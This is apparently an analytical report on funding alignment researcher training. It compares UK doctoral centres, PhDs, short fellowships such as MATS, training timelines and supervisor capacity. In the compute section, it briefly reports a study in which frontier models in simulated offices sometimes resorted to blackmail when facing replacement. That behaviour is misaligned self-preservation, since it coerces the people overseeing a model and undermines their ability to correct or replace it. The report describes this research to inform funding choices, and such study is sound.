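Cohort training costs more than funding students separately. One centre director estimated that it costs 60% more than older models of doctoral funding. That sounds plausible, since a centre has to employ a manager, design courses and pay for retreats, but it is one person's estimate and the figure must vary between centres.

If the estimate is about right, a higher completion rate can't by itself justify a centre's extra cost. A sum that pays for 160 ordinary doctorates would pay for 100 in a centre. At the 75% submission rate in EPSRC's 2021 review, the ordinary route would produce 120 theses, while the centre would produce 100 even if every student finished. To be worth the extra money, the centre therefore has to produce better researchers or bring people into a subject they would not otherwise have entered.

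There is no sign that centres have unusually high completion rates, and in EPSRC's review their students were slightly less likely than others to submit a thesis. WISE, a centre in water informatics, which uses computing and data to understand and manage water, had produced 58 PhDs by December 2024, while 19 students had withdrawn. So 25% of the 77 students with known outcomes withdrew, about what we would expect from EPSRC's average. The final rate will be lower if other students were still writing up. WISE is also only one centre, in a different subject, and AI students probably have more tempting reasons to leave early.

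EPSRC's centres also did poorly in an official mid-term review, which rated fewer than half of them good. The ratings are disputed, and the review came too early to know what most graduates would do. Still, a funder should not assume that a centre will be good simply because it won a hard competition. Reviewers of a bid can assess the academics' reputations and the quality of the plan, but neither shows whether forty supervisors will cooperate.

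The 2022 meeting of AI centres gives more detail about what goes wrong. The representatives had an obvious interest in the scheme's survival, so their complaints are worth taking seriously:

- Some companies promised support at the start and then did not provide it, and the centres had no means of holding them to it.
- Some supervisors did not know what a centre expected of them, or did not agree with it.
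- Students treated the first year of courses as an extra master's degree, and later lost interest in training that did not lead to publications.
- Good centre managers were hard to keep because the job offered little chance of promotion, and each departure took a lot of knowledge with it.

One participant added that if the grant is fixed while prices rise, "the number of students must come down". UKRI allowed for inflation when it set the second-round awards, but it could do less about the other problems. Although it asked bidders to show that their partners were committed, a company can still change its strategy two years later.

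The representatives also said that having two supervisors from different subjects worked well when both took an active part. They reported that group activities led students to start their own joint projects, and that students who took AI methods to other departments sometimes began lasting collaborations. These benefits would have to justify the extra cost, but nobody has measured them well.

The evidence lacks a comparison with similar students outside the centres. Centres recruit from a selected group of universities and choose among many applicants, so their graduates ought to do well even if the training adds nothing. The best comparison would probably be with students who started in the same year, in the same department and under the same supervisors, but with ordinary funding. Many such students exist, and the representatives at the 2022 meeting asked how to manage the very different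 experiences of the two groups. An evaluator could compare how many finish, what they publish and whether they stay in the subject. Some students with ordinary funding attend centre events, which would make the centres' effect look smaller than it is.

UKRI missed one easy chance to use this kind of evidence. Several first-round centres bid again in 2023, and UKRI told applicants that it would give reviewers no information about existing centres. This was fair to newcomers, and bidders could describe their own record, but reviewers deciding how to spend £117 million had no independent account of the results of the previous £100 million.

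### Fixing a theme early

In 2018, when universities prepared their bids for the first round, symbolic AI was a sensible basis for a centre on safety. Researchers could prove properties of symbolic systems that they could not prove of neural networks, and the two London universities had some of the world's leading experts. Progress in AI then came overwhelmingly from neural networks. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four of STAI CDT's five cohorts had already started.

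The academics who ran the centre saw the change, and in 2023 its director, Elizabeth Black, led a bid for a successor called STaR-AI, again with Imperial. It would have trained students in symbolic AI, data-driven AI and hybrids of the two. UKRI shortlisted the bid, but STaR-AI does not appear among the 12 centres it funded. The decision may have had nothing to do with the theme, since more than half of the shortlisted bids failed.

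The original centre was less rigid than its theme suggests. Among its later students are people studying the inside of large language models, a subject that barely existed when the universities wrote the bid. A doctoral project can change in a few weeks if the supervisor agrees, but the supervisors change much more slowly because most have permanent jobs and decades of work in one area. So a student at a centre with an ageing theme can usually find an up-to-date project, but may get less expert help with it.

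An alignment centre would have faced some of the same trouble. In 2018 a typical alignment agenda focused heavily on agents that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, and much less on language models. Supervisors recruited for that agenda would have had to learn a lot of new material by 2023. They would have adapted more easily than specialists in logic, though, because the question of how to make a system pursue the intended goal also applied to language models. A funder that has to fix a theme for eight years should define it by the problem and leave the techniques open.

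It could also commit for less time. The representatives at the 2022 meeting advised new centres to build in flexibility from the start. Germany's Research Training Groups have some of this flexibility. They bring doctoral students together around one topic for up to nine years but have to reapply partway through. An alignment funder could promise two cohorts and release money for the next three after a review. But universities are reluctant to hire staff or design courses for a programme that may end in two years.

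Other countries have schemes that resemble the British one in different ways. The US National Science Foundation pays universities to train graduate students together on interdisciplinary themes. In Munich, two universities run the Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable AI, which is probably closer in subject to STAI CDT than to an alignment group. Both schemes still need many suitable supervisors.

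EPSRC's *Fundamental AI Research Lab* sets out a smaller design, offering one new laboratory a research grant and a six-year training grant of up to £1.9 million for at least ten doctoral students. The training grant comes to at most £190,000 per student, about the same as the upper estimate for the latest centres. The laboratory is also guaranteed 2 million hours a year on graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run AI models. The AI centres had no such guarantee and could not use their grants to buy any piece of equipment costing more than £10,000.

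Ten students need perhaps five supervisors, all of whom could already be working together on the same problem. EPSRC's laboratory may do little for alignment itself, because it is meant for fundamental AI and must avoid duplicating what frontier companies emphasise. But a funder could attach the same kind of training grant to an established alignment group, which would not have to recruit thirty supervisors from other subjects to qualify.

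## What a doctorate adds that shorter training does not

Funders of doctorates assume that three to six years of doctoral study produce a better alignment researcher than the same years spent another way. The gain must be large enough to make up for the delay. The break-even multiplier is how many times more productive the training must make a researcher for that to happen. Nobody seems to have tracked similar people with and without doctorates, so the debate rests mostly on the judgement of researchers who took one route or the other, and on what short research programmes publish about their own alumni.

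### The case for a doctorate

Adam Gleave, a co-founder of the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, argues that a PhD is usually the best way to become a research lead, but he does not recommend it for most jobs in the field. He thinks people learn to choose good problems by predicting how a project will turn out and then seeing whether they were right.

Someone working alone may need six months of experiments to learn that an idea was poor, and so would test only eight ideas in four years. An experienced supervisor can often see the problem in a first conversation and explain it. A student who brings a new idea every week could get feedback on about two hundred in that time. A supervisor's opinion is less reliable than an experiment, but students also hear from postdocs, other professors and senior students. Gleave expects them to learn to predict these people's views and eventually to disagree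 with them for good reasons.

Engineers at AI companies usually get less practice at choosing research problems because their managers set the direction. Gleave thinks they learn to build and run experiments faster than PhD students do, and he recommends such jobs to people who want to be strong contributors to someone else's research. He makes a similar point about research assistants and non-profits with a fixed agenda, where the staff are often too junior to be good mentors. Independent researchers choose their own problems, but most have nobody to tell them when they have chosen badly.

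Gleave also lists simple habits that a PhD drills into students. They compare a new method with a baseline, such as a simple existing method. They run each experiment several times from different random starting points (seeds), because one good run may be luck. They also report confidence intervals, which show how uncertain a result is. He often finds these habits missing from the work of AI safety researchers who have had neither a PhD nor close mentoring. This is one person's impression, and a good mentor could probably teach all three habits in a few weeks. The habits are therefore a reason to provide mentoring of any length, whereas learning to choose problems does seem to take several years.

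Critics of academia reply that many doctorates teach bad habits, such as writing to sound clever and guarding ideas from colleagues, and that some even reward fraud. Gleave agrees that some research groups are like this and advises applicants to ask a supervisor's students hard questions before accepting a place. But he has seen plenty of people with flawed supervisors become good researchers, partly, he thinks, because they also learned from others. He admits that they may simply have been strong when they started.

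The same doubt applies to his observation that most research leads at AI companies seem to have PhDs. Companies have long recruited researchers from doctoral programmes, so most of their leads would have PhDs even if the training added little.

Bilal Chughtai makes a more modest case in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024), which addresses junior researchers who have finished a short programme and have no firm plans. Applying costs around $80 per university and takes between a few days and a few weeks of work. Applicants who get an offer would start many months later, and can turn it down if something better comes up. They can also leave partway through the PhD, although this may upset the supervisor. Chughtai thinks a PhD gives about as much freedom as independent research and much more security than a series of short grants. He takes no strong position on whether someone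 with a good job offer should choose a PhD instead.

This flexibility benefits the student more than the funder. Gleave advises students to spend the first year or two working mainly on other people's ideas and then move to their own. Someone who takes a place as a fallback and leaves after two years has therefore had most of the supervised practice but little of the independent work that was supposed to make them a research lead.

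### Objections and replies

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by a researcher who quit a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany, accepts that a PhD can be the best choice for some people, because it lets them have ideas, watch those ideas fail and slowly get better at judging them. The author warns that the essay's advice against doing one may apply less well in other countries.

One of the essay's main complaints is about feedback. Projects last months or years, and students find out late whether anyone will publish or use the results. They may see their supervisor only once a week, and the supervisor may not be an expert in their topic. Gleave and the essay mostly agree about what matters, though their accounts seem opposed. Gleave considers an hour every other week the minimum that most people need, so a weekly meeting would satisfy him if the supervisor understood the problem. According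 to the essay, companies usually offer more regular guidance, but having a great mentor matters more than the type of employer. They disagree about how many supervisors are good enough. For a funder, this makes the choice of supervisor more important than the choice between a doctorate and a job.

#### Compute and access to models

University researchers have far less computing power than frontier companies, and they can't look inside the most advanced models because the companies keep the weights private. They have no access to unreleased models. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* concludes that doctoral students cannot pursue many important research directions.

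In the discussion under the essay, one researcher who had regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power called this limit "a medium-sized deal". Academics can test an idea on a small language model, with perhaps 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and hope that a group with more money tries it on a large one. Some work needs little computing power, such as mechanistic interpretability, red-teaming, theory and the design of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. University groups can also run a frontier model or give it a little extra training.

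A lot of published safety research falls into these cheaper areas. Interpretability and red-teaming made up 54% of the AI safety papers in Silva's count of conference papers. Company staff wrote some of them, but students can probably find plenty of publishable work in these areas. Researchers may also be choosing problems they can afford to study, which could be part of the reason scalable oversight and deception accounted for only 127 papers between them.

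A funder can solve the computing problem, but only with more money than fellowships have usually offered. Anthropic gives each participant in its Fellows Program about $15,000 a month for computing, or about $60,000 over four months. An Open Phil fellow could receive at most $50,000 for research over five years.

Money can't buy access to private models, and a short programme at a company does not always provide it. OpenAI (2026) gives participants in its new Safety Fellowship no access to its internal systems, only credits for its API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model over the internet. Outside access is still enough for some valuable work. Anthropic's fellows tested 16 frontier models from several companies in simulated offices and found that models from different developers sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. A doctoral student with enough API credits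 could run a similar test on released models, but could not trace the behaviour to particular parts of a private model or check the next model before its public release.

#### Distance from urgent problems

People inside a company hear about safety failures as they happen and know what evidence would change a manager's mind. According to the essay, academics often invent a problem, persuade themselves that it matters and spend years on it. Most of their papers, in the author's opinion, have no effect on the world. Fundamental research is a partial exception, since it is meant to contribute to later breakthroughs and nobody expects a company to adopt it immediately.

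Gleave concedes most of this. He says a PhD teaches students to predict whether a project will work, but does very little to teach them whether the result would matter for safety, unless others in the department care about alignment. He suggests that students make up for this by attending safety workshops, working from an office shared by safety researchers, or interning with a safety team. A funder could include such a placement in an award, which would cost much less than moving the whole project into a company.

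#### Mental health and length

The essay also warns that doctoral students tend to be unhappy. They work alone on hard problems, wait months for encouragement, and depend on reviewers whose decisions can seem random. The author experienced this and eventually left, feeling unproductive and no longer believing in the work. Gleave accepts that graduate students' mental health is notoriously bad, but he attributes much of this to open-ended research itself. He suspects that independent researchers and staff at some alignment non-profits may be no better off. More structured jobs are often easier on people, but somebody else usually chooses the problems. If Gleave is right, taking a different route to becoming a research lead would remove only some of the strain.

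The last objection is that a doctorate can take three to seven years. Gleave himself says that training as a research lead looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within five years, but Alex Lawsen argues in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* that such forecasts should make little difference to the decision.

### Short research programmes

For funders, the main alternative to supporting a doctorate is supporting a short research programme. The table compares three of the best-known programmes. The MATS publication rate is based on a tracker of alumni papers in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* and covers people whose last cohort was between the fifth and the eighth. The figure for later jobs comes from Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS.

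| Programme | Length | Money for computing | Published work | Later jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | about $15,000 a month | over 65% of fellows | over 35% joined Anthropic full-time |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | nearly 5 months | API credits and other support | expected from every fellow | first group finishes in February 2027 |
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, with an optional extension | up to $16,000 a month | 69% of 295 fellows | about 80% in AI safety |

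More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's programme since early 2025, several times the number of doctoral students that the Open Phil and Buterin fellowships supported in eight years. The organisations themselves reported all the results in the table, and each benefits from looking successful.

Short programmes cost less per person than a doctorate but more per week. When Kidd was raising money for the 2026 programmes, he put the cost of each additional MATS fellow at $40,800. The average Open Phil award would have paid for five such places. But that works out at $3,400 a week for a 12-week place, whereas four years of British stipend and fees come to about $700 a week. The comparison is inexact because the MATS figure covers much more, including housing and computing.

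The cost has probably risen since then. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks. A fellow who used the full computing budget would cost about $60,000 before housing, meals and travel.

#### What people learn in three or four months

These programmes can produce good research quickly because much of the thinking has happened before the fellow arrives. At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor's help. One such project discovered subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. For example, if a model that prefers owls generates lists of numbers, a second copy of the same model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. A newcomer on such a project learns how to run careful experiments and what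 an important question looks like, but gets much less practice at finding one.

When MATS surveyed people who stayed on for a four-month extension in 2024, they generally felt that they had just begun to build momentum in the ten-week main programme and were far from having publishable results. Publication rates are consistent with this. In the cohorts used for the table, 75% of those who stayed for an extension later published something, compared with 59% of those who did not. Some of that gap must be due to selection, because applicants for the extension needed their mentor's endorsement.

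The 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 raised a related concern. They valued fellowships as a chance to watch someone work, but said that three-month projects were often too short to show who was independent and who did well only under close supervision. They called research taste, the ability to pick promising directions without constant guidance, perhaps the hardest skill to develop. Most of the technical organisations also expected people who create new research agendas to become more valuable within two years. These impressions come from a small set of interviews. They support the part of Gleave's argument about what is hardest to provide in a short programme, but they don't show that a PhD provides it.

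### What the alumni figures can show

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the broadest look at what fellows do afterwards. Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants from nine programmes and estimated that about 80% were working in AI safety. Around 4.5%, or roughly 30 people, were at frontier companies but outside the safety teams, and some of them may be making models more capable.

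The 80% is, as Clay says, a rough indication. He used AI tools to collect some of the data and judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety. People who left the field are probably less likely to list an AI safety fellowship on their profile. The profiles include both recent fellows and people who finished years ago, so the figure doesn't measure retention over any specific period. Just under a third of the profiles come from policy or journalism programmes, which makes the result less useful to someone who wants alignment researchers.

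Results for a single group can be quite different. Five months after the 2024 extension ended, MATS heard from 18 of its 36 participants. A third of them were doing independent research, 22% were in PhD programmes and 17% had no work. Most had hoped to join a frontier company's safety team, but MATS found no clear case of anyone doing so. Eighteen people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and AI safety hiring has changed since then, but a funder should not assume that a short programme leads directly to a job.

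#### Would they have done well anyway?

We would expect people who were already promising to do well. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort and about 120 received offers, according to an unsigned analysis of MATS (2026) selection data. A programme that accepts one applicant in eighteen could have impressive alumni even if it taught them nothing. Selective PhD programmes have the same problem, so we can learn little about which training is better by comparing their graduates.

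MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, from the same analysis, gives a small piece of evidence on the value of earlier education by comparing fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings. Across three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows, the information in the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings. No factor, including level of education, was a strong predictor in every cohort, so fellows with more education did not reliably do better. But the fellows had all passed a demanding selection, so those with less education must have had other strengths. The mentors were also rating work on short, supervised projects, where the ability to set an agenda matters least.

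Many MATS participants have said that they would otherwise have done something close to alignment research. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, where participants could choose more than one answer, 24% said they might have done alignment research alone, 13% might have done it with a mentor, and 21% might have worked at a technology company outside alignment. Kidd says that MATS aims mainly to speed people up, because training a researcher takes a long apprenticeship and mentors are scarce. On that view, a fellow who would have entered the field eventually still counts as a success, though a smaller one than a fellow who would never have entered it.

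Part of the benefit may also be better job prospects. In a 2025 survey, 32 MATS alumni said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV helps its holder, but the field gains nothing if it only moves them ahead of an equally good candidate for the same job.

A PhD place may be more likely than a job at a safety organisation to add a researcher to the field. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* notes that a safety organisation with a vacancy would otherwise have hired another safety researcher, whereas a PhD student may take a university place from someone with no interest in safety. In that case the field gains a researcher whom the university helps to pay for.

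*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* points out that no one has yet measured how many people a short programme brings into the field who would not have come otherwise. MATS is large enough to try comparing its participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place, which most doctoral fellowships are too small to do. It put about 63 applicants on its waiting list in summer 2026. With 63 people on each side of the cutoff, and about 70% of them staying in the field, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 16 percentage points. Combining three such cohorts would reduce it to about 9, enough to detect a large effect.

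#### The same people often do both

Many people also do both a doctorate and a short programme. MATS reported that 10% of its summer 2023 participants were in a PhD programme and 13% had finished one. Some do the doctorate afterwards, like the 22% in the extension survey. Others return to short programmes after graduating. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists someone with a PhD in alignment from King's College London who had already completed two other short programmes. Several funders could record the same resulting paper or job, and each might reasonably claim some of the credit.

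Combining a short placement with a doctorate is a sensible use of money. The placement puts doctoral students in contact with people who know which problems are urgent, and the doctorate gives students years to pursue their own ideas. At Kidd's price of $40,800, a placement would raise the cost of a four-year British studentship by a little over a quarter.

### Which roles need a doctorate

A university faculty post in computer science is the only role that both Chughtai and *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* treat as requiring a doctorate. There are few of these posts, but the people in them train the next doctoral students. A short programme can't replace the degree for a future professor, though it may help them find a good research question.

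The evidence is much less clear for research leads outside universities. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* notes that the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. Two exceptional people are weak evidence about everyone else, and interpretability is also a field where, as Gleave says, experiments produce results quickly and working without a mentor is less of a disadvantage. A doctorate probably adds most in areas where an experiment takes months or progress depends heavily on theory, since a beginner there has few other ways to learn which ideas are bad.

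Some government jobs may favour applicants with a PhD. Chughtai believes that large organisations, such as government agencies, rely on qualifications when they can't judge technical ability. He offers no data, and a specialist body such as the UK AI Security Institute can presumably judge ability better than an ordinary ministry. In policy work more generally, a PhD may make an adviser more credible to people who can't assess the research.

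Most other roles don't seem to need a doctorate. Anthropic does not require its fellows to have a PhD, published papers or earlier experience in machine learning, and OpenAI says it puts research ability ahead of credentials. Neither company reports how many of the people it accepts have a PhD. Kidd, who has a doctorate in physics, does not believe AI safety research requires one, though he thinks applying for a computer science PhD is among the best options for many people whom safety programmes reject. Engineers who build and run experiments can learn faster in a good team than in a PhD, and Gleave thinks an engineering job at a top safety non-profit is probably better than a PhD in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety.

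## How long the returns take

A doctoral training centre enrols its first students about two years after the funder opens a call for bids, and those students need another four years or more to graduate. They publish some of their research before then, but do much of their independent work later. A funder can shorten the paperwork at the start, but it has little control over how quickly people become good researchers.

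### From the decision to the first students

SAINTS, York's centre in safety assurance, took nearly two years to get from UKRI's funding call to its first students, which shows how slowly a large public scheme gets going. Before UKRI could fund any centres in that round, a government department and the Treasury had to approve its business case, a step that private foundations don't face. UKRI had announced the call by 27 November 2022. Universities had until 23 February 2023 to submit outlines, according to C2D3's *UKRI*, a notice to researchers in Cambridge. UKRI held its selection panels on 25 and 26 April and invited York to submit a full bid. The University of York's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of AI experts established at York* (2023) announced the bid's success on 31 October and gave 2024/25 as the first cohort's starting year.

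The previous round also took about a year and a half to get from outlines to enrolment. Its outlines were due on 28 March 2018, according to Bournemouth University's *Funding opportunity UKRI Centres for Doctoral Training in Artificial Intelligence call* (2018), and its first students started in 2019.

Most PhD students start in the autumn, so a funder who approves a grant a few weeks late can lose a whole year. Centres can rush to avoid this, but they may then recruit late, and some strong candidates have probably accepted other places by April. Northumbria University's *Apply to join our UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training*, a call from another centre in the same round, set a deadline of 8 April for starting in September 2024. The university set an earlier deadline of 10 January for the following year's cohort.

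The first SAINTS students are on a four-year course and should finish around autumn 2028, nearly six years after UKRI opened the call. This cohort will have only about 12 students if the centre divides its planned 60 places equally among five cohorts. The fifth cohort will start as the first finishes, and will finish in about 2032. The average graduation date will therefore be around 2030, eight years after the call opened.

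An individual fellowship can start sooner. The Future of Life Institute closed its last doctoral round on 21 November 2025, about ten months before a successful applicant would normally start a PhD. Someone already enrolled could use the money almost at once.

### From enrolment to a degree

American computer scientists who earned PhDs in 2024 finished a median of 5.7 years after starting their doctoral programme, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*, which uses the government's Survey of Earned Doctorates. The median graduate was 30 years old and had finished a bachelor's degree eight years earlier. Part of the difference between the eight years and the 5.7 is time spent on a separate master's degree or in a job.

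The median time to complete a doctorate in computer and information sciences has barely changed. It was 5.7 years in 2014, 5.8 in 2019 and 5.6 in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*. AI research changed greatly over that decade, so a funder probably shouldn't count on faster research tools to shorten the degree.

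These medians cover only people who finished, and they slightly understate the wait in a growing subject. The 2024 graduates included quick students from large recent intakes and slow students from smaller, older ones, so quick students were a larger share of the graduates than they would be in any single intake.

Funders may care more about the time from award to degree, since many fellows are already partway through a PhD when they win. The US National Academies followed people who received minority graduate fellowships between 1979 and 1981, and found that more of them finished in the fifth year after the award than in any other year. In the corresponding general programme, almost 90% of the fellows who eventually finished did so within seven years. A five-year award to a new American student will therefore often run out some months before the student finishes.

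The usual British figure of four years is a target for submitting the thesis. UKRI tells its centres to design projects so that students can submit within the funded period, but examination and corrections take more time. Bath's ART-AI centre roughly met the target, since its first students started in 2019 and the first theses came in during 2023–24. A new doctoral student in Britain should therefore graduate a year or more before one who starts in the United States on the same day.

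### First papers and first projects as a leader

Nobody seems to have measured how soon alignment students publish their first papers, but the conference calendar sets a rough minimum. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, takes submissions in May and meets in December. A student who starts in October and spends about eighteen months on courses and a first project can post a preprint in the second year and present the paper early in the third.

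Some fellows have been faster than this. Stephen Casper, Xin Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar won Buterin fellowships in 2022. The following year all three co-wrote a paper on the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. But they may have started their PhDs well before they won.

Zhijing Jin, another 2022 fellow, became a supervisor unusually quickly, and within about three years of her award she was helping other people produce safety research. She is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. The Future of Life Institute lists at least seven 2025 papers from her lab under AI safety. Each has someone else as first author, normally the person who did most of the work. One paper is about harmful requests that language models fail to refuse, and another is about how further training can weaken a model's safeguards.

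Her training took longer than those three years. The institute gives the year of her fellowship but not the year she began her PhD. She was first author of a paper on moral judgement at NeurIPS 2022, which she would have submitted months before receiving any funding from a fellowship starting that autumn. She is the only one of the 15 Buterin doctoral fellows the institute lists as a professor, so her career is a poor basis for a funder's plans.

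A cautious plan would allow about two years after the doctorate for most people to start leading projects, and three or more for them to start supervising a doctoral student. These are guesses based on the usual length of a postdoc. People who join companies may lead a project sooner, and many who stay in universities never get a post that lets them supervise.

### A grant decided in early 2027

The table below applies these lengths to a decision made in January 2027. The centre's funder has a call ready to publish and moves slightly faster than UKRI did. The American fellowship goes to new students, who have already missed the usual December deadlines for starting a PhD in 2027. The postdoc lasts two years and goes to someone who can begin in autumn 2027.

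| Year | UK training centre | US doctoral fellowship | Postdoctoral post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Universities submit bids | Students apply for awards and PhD places | Researcher starts in autumn |
| 2028 | First cohort starts in autumn | Fellows start in autumn | First preprints |
| 2029 | Courses and first projects | Courses and first projects | More papers; post ends |
| 2030 | First papers | First papers | Researcher leads projects, and may take on a doctoral student |
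| 2031 | Papers from two cohorts | More independent projects | Research continues in the next job |
| 2032 | First cohort submits theses; fifth cohort starts | More independent projects | Research continues |
| 2033 | First graduates are in postdocs or jobs | Quick students graduate | Research continues |
| 2034 | Some graduates lead projects | Median student graduates | A British doctoral student could graduate |
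| 2035 | Some graduates begin to supervise | Graduates are in postdocs or jobs | Further students may graduate |
| 2036 | Fifth cohort submits theses | Some graduates lead projects | Further students may graduate |

The postdoctoral post produces a possible research leader about four years sooner than the British centre and six years sooner than the American fellowship, because someone else has already paid for the doctorate. For the same reason, postdoctoral posts don't add to the number of people with PhDs.

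Funding existing students is another way to save time. An American who has completed two years by autumn 2027 would typically graduate in 2031, three years before a fellow who starts in 2028. However, a larger share of existing students would probably have done alignment research without the funding.

By the end of 2032, soon after the first theses, the centre's students would have spent about 55% of the time the grant pays for, or about 45% of the research time if the first year of each doctorate goes entirely on courses. So roughly half of the students' research comes before almost anyone has a degree, and nearly all of the leadership comes afterwards.

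### When the second generation outnumbers the first

Doctoral funding can return the most when graduates go on to train other researchers. Let *f* be the share of graduates who become doctoral supervisors, and *n* the number of students who finish a doctorate under each supervisor per decade. A hundred graduates then produce 100 × *f* × *n* new graduates per decade, once their first students begin to finish.

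Those students don't finish straight away. If graduates wait *s* years after their own degrees before taking on a student, and each student takes *d* years, the second generation catches up with the first after

*s* + *d* + 10 ÷ (*f* × *n*) years.

The examples below use three years for *s* and four for *d*. The dates apply to a first cohort that graduates in 2032, as at the centre described above.

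| Graduates who become supervisors | Students finishing per supervisor each decade | Years until the generations are equal | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 47 | 2079 |
| 10% | 5 | 27 | 2059 |
| 20% | 5 | 17 | 2049 |
| 20% | 10 | 12 | 2044 |

At 5%, the second generation would probably never catch up, because the supervisors would retire first. Over a 30-year supervising career, the second generation becomes larger only if *f* × *n* is more than about one third. Even 20% may be optimistic for AI, since most new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada go into industry.

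The new students also have to work on alignment, and they must not just take the places of other alignment students. If only half of a supervisor's students meet both conditions, the 17 years in the third row become 27. The formula leaves out the third generation, which could begin to graduate after about 14 years, but including it would make little difference in the faster cases.

Short programmes can produce a second generation much sooner. Suppose 20% of graduates begin mentoring two years after their degrees, and each takes on two people a year for three-month projects. Within five years of the first cohort's graduation, they would have mentored as many people as were in that cohort. Most of those people would still need years more experience before they could lead research, so they are not equivalent to new PhDs.

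### The National Defense Education Act

The United States paid for a much larger expansion of doctoral training after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The National Defense Education Act became law on 2 September 1958 (Federal Education Policy, *National Defense Education Act of 1958*). It authorised 1,000 graduate fellowships for 1959–60, which the government awarded through participating universities (Monthly Catalog, *National defense graduate fellowships, 1959-60*). The first fellows could therefore start about a year after the Act passed, while the UKRI centres needed nearly two years from the call.

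The number of American doctorates then rose from 8,838 in 1958 to 34,458 in 1972. Much of this rise would probably have happened anyway, because the annual number had grown by an average of about 7% a year for a century. The table compares the totals in the National Academies' *Historical Trends* with what 7% growth would have produced from two starting years.

| Year | Doctorates awarded | At 7% growth from 1950 | At 7% growth from 1958 |
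|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 8,838 | 11,200 | 8,800 |
| 1961 | 10,827 | 13,800 | 10,800 |
| 1964 | 14,951 | 16,900 | 13,300 |
| 1967 | 21,216 | 20,600 | 16,200 |
| 1970 | 31,489 | 25,300 | 19,900 |
| 1972 | 34,458 | 29,000 | 22,800 |

The year 1950 is a better starting point than 1958 for measuring extra doctorates, because the number awarded in 1950 was almost exactly what 7% annual growth from 1925 would have produced. Measured from 1950, the country was still catching up in the mid-1960s and had no surplus until 1967, nine years after the Act. Measured from 1958, extra doctorates appear in 1962 and make up more than a third of the total by 1970, but some of that growth was recovery from the Second World War. The war had interrupted many people's undergraduate studies, and the National Academies explain that the resulting gap reached the PhD level in about 1957.

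The Act can't have caused much of the early growth. The number of doctorates rose by 8% in 1961 and 11% in 1962, when fellows who started in autumn 1959 had been studying for three years at most. If they took as long as the fellows of 1979–81, more of them graduated in 1964 than in any other year. Even if half of the first 1,000 fellows had graduated that year, they would have accounted for about a twelfth of the increase since 1958.

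Other funding arrived at the same time. *Physics Today* (1961) reported that the National Science Foundation had awarded nearly 3,600 science fellowships that spring, mostly for graduate study. Rapidly rising research spending also created more paid work for students in university laboratories. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, credits the combination of research spending and both sets of fellowships with drawing many young Americans into science. *The National Defense Education Act of 1958* (Flattau, Bracken and colleagues, 2005), a review for the White House, concluded more cautiously that the Act's fellowships and three of its other parts "contributed to general upward trends".

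Some federal fellowships also replaced awards that universities would have made themselves. When federal awards multiplied in the mid-1960s, Harvard enlarged its own fellowships to compete and offered fewer of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Fellowships for GSAS to Be Larger*. Nationally, though, such replacement seems to have been limited. In *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used records of nearly all American science and engineering PhDs since 1950 and compared changes in support from different government agencies. They estimate that each additional government-funded student adds roughly one PhD.

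That estimate is much better evidence of fellowships' effect than the rise in the national total. If it holds for the 1958 Act, the fellowships probably added about one doctorate for each fellow who finished, mostly five to seven years after the award. An alignment funder can't learn from it how many of the extra students would choose alignment, which depends on the terms of the award and the supervisors available.

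The boom ended in the early 1970s. The US Department of Defense had been one of the largest funders of university research, but by the middle of the decade it had cut its support by nearly two thirds. *Retreating from Science*, a study of those cuts, links them to later declines in the number of university scientists, PhDs and research results. It also finds that early-career scientists who had depended on the department's money in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, often for industry. An alignment funder that pays for doctorates but stops before its graduates are established could lose some of them in the same way, just as they become able to train others.

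## What limits a rapid expansion

A government could fund hundreds of extra doctoral places almost at once, but finding enough supervisors would be much harder. At UKRI's minimum rates, 300 more British students a year would cost about £32 million for each intake in stipends and fees, which is small for a national research budget. Earlier booms in science funding ended badly for many young researchers, so a government would also need to plan for the years after the number of places stops growing.

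### How many students the field can supervise

A supervisor who can manage four students at once, each of whom stays for four years, can take on one new student a year on average. For a whole field, the sum is:

*places a year* = *willing supervisors* × *students each can supervise* ÷ *years per student*

Nobody seems to have counted the academics who would supervise alignment students, so the table below uses invented numbers. It starts with 100 supervisors who have three students each.

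| Assumption | Supervisors | Students each | Years per student | Places a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 3 | 4 | 75 |
| Everyone takes one more student | 100 | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| 50 academics also join from nearby subjects | 150 | 4 | 4 | 150 |
| Everyone takes six students | 100 | 6 | 4 | 150 |
| Four students each, but at the American median length | 100 | 4 | 5.7 | 70 |

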